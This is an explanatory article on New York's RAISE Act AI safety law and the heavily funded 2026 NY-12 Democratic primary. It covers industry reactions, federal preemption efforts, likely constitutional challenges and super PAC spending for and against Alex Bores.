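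Bores told Transformer that groups which had "lost the substantive debate" were trying to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money". He said that some California venture capital groups had declined to comment on his drafts and then paid to defeat the bill. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that venture capitalists had also put heavy pressure on the talks over the chapter amendment. Bores had a good case against the start-up ads, which misdescribed his bill. He was less fair to opponents as a whole, because their arguments about open models and the word "unreasonable" were serious.

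### Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that his company, which the bill would regulate, had given feedback on it and still had concerns. He called key definitions unclear and the 72-hour deadline too short. He also said that a company might get no chance to fix a faulty safety plan before the state took action, and that multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations could endanger smaller companies. He wanted state bills to cover only transparency and said a single national rule would be ideal.

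Bores called parts of this "misleading and/or inflammatory". He answered that:

- the bill covered only companies spending over $100 million on final training runs
- courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations
- financial companies already report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and the first report under his bill could be short
- a right to correct violations before any penalty would make enforcement "effectively toothless"

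The June text supports Bores on fines and reports. It tied penalties to the severity of the violation and required a report to give only the date, the reason the event qualified and a brief description. Clark had a point about the definitions. One kind of safety incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which could describe a lot of ordinary agent behavior. A developer would have had to decide within three days whether such an event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

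OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill that June. After Hochul signed it, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said that the New York and California laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". Anthropic had not necessarily changed its mind, because the agreed rewrite was much closer to the transparency law Clark had asked for. The rewrite did, however, keep the 72-hour deadline and add no right to correct violations. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret, because it supported the law while its president, Greg Brockman, was funding the super PAC that attacked Bores for writing it.

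### Attempts to override state laws

Opponents of state regulation were also trying to block it through Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, without replacing them with federal safety rules. Andrews noted that Congress was still considering this moratorium when New York passed the RAISE Act. *State AI patchwork takes shape*, from the start-up advocacy group Engine, described the moratorium as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill.

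President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the bill. He directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an AI Litigation Task Force to bring the challenges. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a win in court.

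In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which has no legal force. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, called it the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

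As of early December 2026, Congress had apparently not passed a law displacing the RAISE Act, and no one appeared to have sued over it. New York was registering developers for the law's January 1 start.

### Possible lawsuits

DWT lists three arguments that the federal government might use against state AI laws. The first is that rules against bias force models to give false answers, but the RAISE Act has no such rules. The second is that a state law compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and the third is that it burdens trade between states.

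Perault and Ramaswamy set out the trade argument in detail. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even when Congress has not legislated. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

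The test is hard to meet. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Those farmers could change all their operations, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there, and could pass on at least some of the cost. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack these options because they cannot train a separate model for each state, keep an open model out of New York or raise the price of a free product.

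This is a serious argument for open models, but Perault and Ramaswamy overstate what the June bill did. They write that a New York plaintiff could have blocked a model's release, but only the attorney general could sue. They also say that nothing in the bill strengthened protection against harmful AI, although it required safeguards and banned unreasonably dangerous releases.

The final law is harder to attack on these grounds because it adds little to what companies must do for California, and most of it does not apply to start-ups. A challenger could reply that a near-copy of SB 53 also brings few local benefits, but would have to prove that the burden clearly outweighs them. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) concedes that judges almost never have the data to make this comparison well.

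The rewrite did less to weaken the First Amendment argument. Hedger relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court found that California was compelling speech by making companies give opinions about the potential harms of their websites. He argued that safety protocols raise the same problem. The final law mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so the objection applies to more of it than of the June bill, whose main prohibition concerned releasing a product. However, the appeals court covers western states, and its rulings do not bind federal courts in New York.

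### What Bores said about a federal law

Bores agreed with his opponents that a federal law would be better than a state law. He told Transformer in October 2025 that he would strongly prefer one, but that "the optimal version is one that exists."

He said that government should set "a basic floor of safety", because companies had failed to live up to the spirit of the promises they made to the White House in 2023. He did not list the terms that a federal law would need. By his reasoning, though, a law that only repeated voluntary promises would not be enough, and blocking state laws without replacing them would be worse, because companies would be free to cut corners under pressure from rivals.

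The March 2025 version of Bores's bill said it would not apply where federal law preempted it. The June version dropped that clause, but this changed little because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law anyway.

The final law allows federal rules to replace New York's on one subject, incident reporting. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to New York's, the new office may let developers follow those instead. A developer that does so must notify the office and send it copies of its federal reports, and breaking the federal standard also violates the New York law. The law has no such provision for safety frameworks or registration, so companies would still have to meet New York's requirements for both unless Congress or a court decided otherwise.

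## The campaign for New York's 12th congressional district

In October 2025 Bores announced that he would run for the US House seat of Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who was retiring after more than 30 years in Congress. The 12th district covers upper and midtown Manhattan and votes so heavily Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026 would in practice be Nadler's successor. Governor Hochul had not yet acted on the RAISE Act, so for the first two months of his run Bores was also campaigning for her to sign it.

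### Leading the Future picks its first target

On November 17, Leading the Future named Bores as the first candidate it would try to defeat. The super PAC had launched in August with over $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI search company Perplexity and others. Its leaders, the political strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, accused Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" and called for one national framework instead, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores replied that people who feared regulation by someone who understood their business were "telling on themselves", and he was using the attack to raise money that same morning.

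Bores had not expected the bill to make him such an enemy of the industry. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Politico Magazine article, describes him eagerly working through drafts with industry contacts while a friend who ran a start-up warned him, "Brother, these are not your friends." Some in the industry saw the bill as "a line in the sand".

Bores (2026) recalls in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that Leading the Future first promised to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised that to at least $10 million. He says its founders wanted to "make an example" of him. The group described its plans in similar terms, promising to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates" who played "political games" with American leadership in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose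 their fear factor*.

The campaign against Bores continued after Hochul rewrote the bill. Leading the Future accepted the version she signed but still called his views extreme, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*. It had some reason to worry about what he would do in Washington. The federal plan he released in February included independent safety testing of powerful models and an "AI dividend" paid for by a tax on large AI companies, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). The testing would have brought back the idea of outside checks, which he had given up in Albany.

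### The advertisements and Palantir

Think Big, a super PAC in Leading the Future's network, released the first advertisement in December 2025. The ad focused heavily on criticizing Bores for wanting to regulate AI at the state level, as Gold reported for CNN in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

Other ads attacked him over his years at Palantir. *Consider Supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the attack ads never mentioned AI safety because the group's position on it was so unpopular. That is wrong about the December ad, but the tactic makes sense, since few Democratic primary voters in Manhattan would turn against a candidate for regulating AI companies, while many more might do so because he had worked for a contractor of Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

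Bores answered that he had quit in 2019 when Palantir renewed its contract with the agency. In February 2026, Bloomberg News published conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputed. The main reports on the primary result do not mention that dispute. It was odd for Leading the Future to criticize him over Palantir when one of its own backers had co-founded the company. But the supporter's essay overstates the connection by calling the group "a PAC sponsored by Palantir".

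The groups supporting Bores centered their message on the attacks against him. In one ad, they told voters that "AI oligarchs" and a major Trump donor were spending millions to buy the seat.

### The money on each side

Think Big had spent $1.1 million against Bores by February 19, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026) put the industry's total against him above $2.4 million on April 9. It was $7.6 million by June 17, and on election night the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) put it at more than $8 million. So more than two thirds of the money came in the last eleven weeks. Bores said in his concession statement that his opponents had spent over $10 million, which is what they had pledged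 but about $2 million more than the published tallies.

His supporters spent more than twice as much. Politico counted over $18 million in ads by super PACs that favor strict AI rules. About $12 million of that came from the network around Public First Action, a nonprofit set up to oppose Leading the Future by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart.

The network backed Bores through Jobs and Democracy PAC, its super PAC for Democrats, starting with $450,000 in February. The PAC's federal filing for April to June shows that it received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and most of the $3.4 million that a sister super PAC had raised, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It had about $1.3 million left at the end of June.

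Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and an investor in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. He said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates. The super PAC Guardrails Alliance joined five days before the vote with $250,000 of ads. Teachers' and professors' unions, the Working Families Party and some tech workers fund the group, which had raised $5 million, according to *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026).

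In a statement to Janssen (2026) for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, Leading the Future said the other side had spent $21 million through "5 dark-money super PACs". The term "dark money" was partly fair. A super PAC must name its donors, but when a donor is a nonprofit like Public First Action, the filing does not show who gave to the nonprofit. Most of Jobs and Democracy's money that spring came this way.

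Comparisons of Think Big's $8 million with the other side's $18 million leave out Micah Lasher's biggest supporter, former mayor Michael Bloomberg, for whom Lasher once worked. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Bloomberg put $10 million behind Lasher. Federal law limits direct gifts to a candidate to a few thousand dollars, so the money must have gone to an outside group. If Bloomberg's money is added to Think Big's, each side had about $18 million.

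News reports gave very different totals for the race because they counted different things. The largest, over $40 million, appears in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026).

| Total | Published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $12 million | The New York Times, June 6 | Outside spending for and against Bores, with more than two weeks still to go |
| Roughly $20 million | Washington Examiner, June 23 | Spending by AI interest groups |
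| About $26 million | Politico, after the primary | $8 million against Bores and $18 million for him |
| $27 million | Rogelberg, June 26 | The same two sides, with $19 million for Bores |
| Over $40 million | Gioino, September 15 | All outside money in the race |

The last figure is the least certain. Gioino links it to the June 17 article by Brown and colleagues, which contains no such total. Bloomberg's money and the AI groups' spending add up to about $36 million, so a total above $40 million is possible if other groups spent a few million more. Gioino also calls the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle, but the advertising tracker AdImpact ranked it second, behind one in Kentucky. The day before the vote, WYSU (2026) reported a similar number, $43.3 million, but that was what AI super PACs had spent on congressional races nationwide.

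### Anthropic's gift

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on February 12, a week before the network's first spending for Bores became public. Many news outlets assumed the gift was paying for campaign ads, and Fortune claimed in its headline on the article by Brown and colleagues that Anthropic had spent $10 million "to rescue him".

In April, however, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* adds that Anthropic disclosed this only when asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. When the company gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

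If Public First Action kept to those terms, Anthropic's money did not buy ads for Bores, but it could still have helped him indirectly. A nonprofit of this type may not make election work its primary activity, which usually means spending less than half its money on it. Each dollar from Anthropic that went to public education would therefore have let the group spend almost a dollar from other donors on elections. Carson said he had raised $30 million from other donors before Anthropic gave anything.

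People at Anthropic also gave money without this restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, donated $1 million to Public First, the sister super PAC that passed most of its money to Jobs and Democracy that spring. On the other side, Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million to Leading the Future by April, and reports on the group's donors list Brockman, not OpenAI. Executives, investors and allied groups did the spending that press accounts described as a war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

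### The result of June 23, 2026

Lasher won, with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35% when 98% of scanners had reported, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, had 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and the anti-Trump lawyer George Conway 6%.

In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Before the vote, Carson had said that his group wanted Bores but would "win either way" because it was comfortable with Lasher.

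### Did the attacks cost Bores the seat?

The margin was about four points, so $8 million of attack ads could have decided the race. But Lasher had large advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for both Nadler and Hochul, and both endorsed him, Nadler on February 9. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026) notes that City & State had described him as the "heir apparent" to the seat, and Rogelberg writes that he was expected to win.

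Voters also had little chance to reject AI regulation, because Bores's main rival had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Few Americans seem to vote on the subject anyway. In a national survey of more than 6,000 people by the research firm Blue Rose, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues. The election result is therefore poor evidence that candidates lose by standing up to AI companies.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, argues that the attacks helped Bores. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026), he said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin is an ally of Bores, and he gave no poll to support the number. Even if the number is right, Bores might have risen without the attacks, because he had been in the race for only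 about a month when Leading the Future targeted him, and most candidates become better known as a campaign goes on. Ballotpedia counted him among the four leaders in polling, fundraising and local coverage as of April, before most of the money on either side was spent.

The attacks brought Bores money. Larsen gave them as his reason for joining in, and Guardrails Alliance built its ads around them. But the help also gave his rivals a new line of attack, because voters who disliked tech money in politics could hold it against Bores as easily as against his opponents. At a debate reported by Fortune (2026), Lasher said that Bores was telling "half the story" by complaining about the company trying to defeat him without mentioning Anthropic or the crypto billionaire on his own side. Schlossberg told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

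The attacks probably did more to make Bores a contender than to defeat him, since without them he would have had neither the national attention nor most of the $18 million. This can't be tested, and in NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, Moore (2026) thought it unclear whether the attention had brought him closer to winning.

Leading the Future had also wanted to frighten other politicians, but its success looks doubtful. In its election-night statement, the group did not mention Bores and referred to "strong and smart guardrails". A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not "crazy" to argue that the group should have backed Bores, because Lasher's support for a data center moratorium could hurt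 the industry more. But Bores had co-sponsored a bill for a one-year moratorium in New York, so he and Lasher differed less than this argument suggests.

Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because the race had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He had a point about the result, which was Public First Action's only loss in the 11 races where it had backed a candidate, according to CNBC. But a group that wants to deter legislators has to show that it can punish them at a bearable cost, and this attempt drew far more money for Bores than against him.

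### Who Decides

On September 15, 2026, Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. It had raised $10 million and wanted to raise another $20 million in 2027, ahead of the 2028 elections. Bores told Gioino that he was not trying to outspend Leading the Future, although he wished he had the resources. The group plans to work in 11 battleground states through organizations already active there.

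It aims to get the Democratic Party and the advocacy groups the party trusts to agree on AI policy. Bores said he wanted to help those groups develop their own agendas, with "a shared floor" of measures they all support. He had some experience with this, because a coalition of 55 organizations had backed the RAISE Act. He argued that voters already know what they think about Medicare, while with AI "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs".

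Bores said that 80% of Americans want more regulation of AI. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March found somewhat less support, with 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans saying that the government had done too little. Bores also said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and that 16 members of Congress had done so in the week before the launch, after a resignation at Anthropic drew attention to AI safety. All of them were Democrats, though he said he would listen to anyone.
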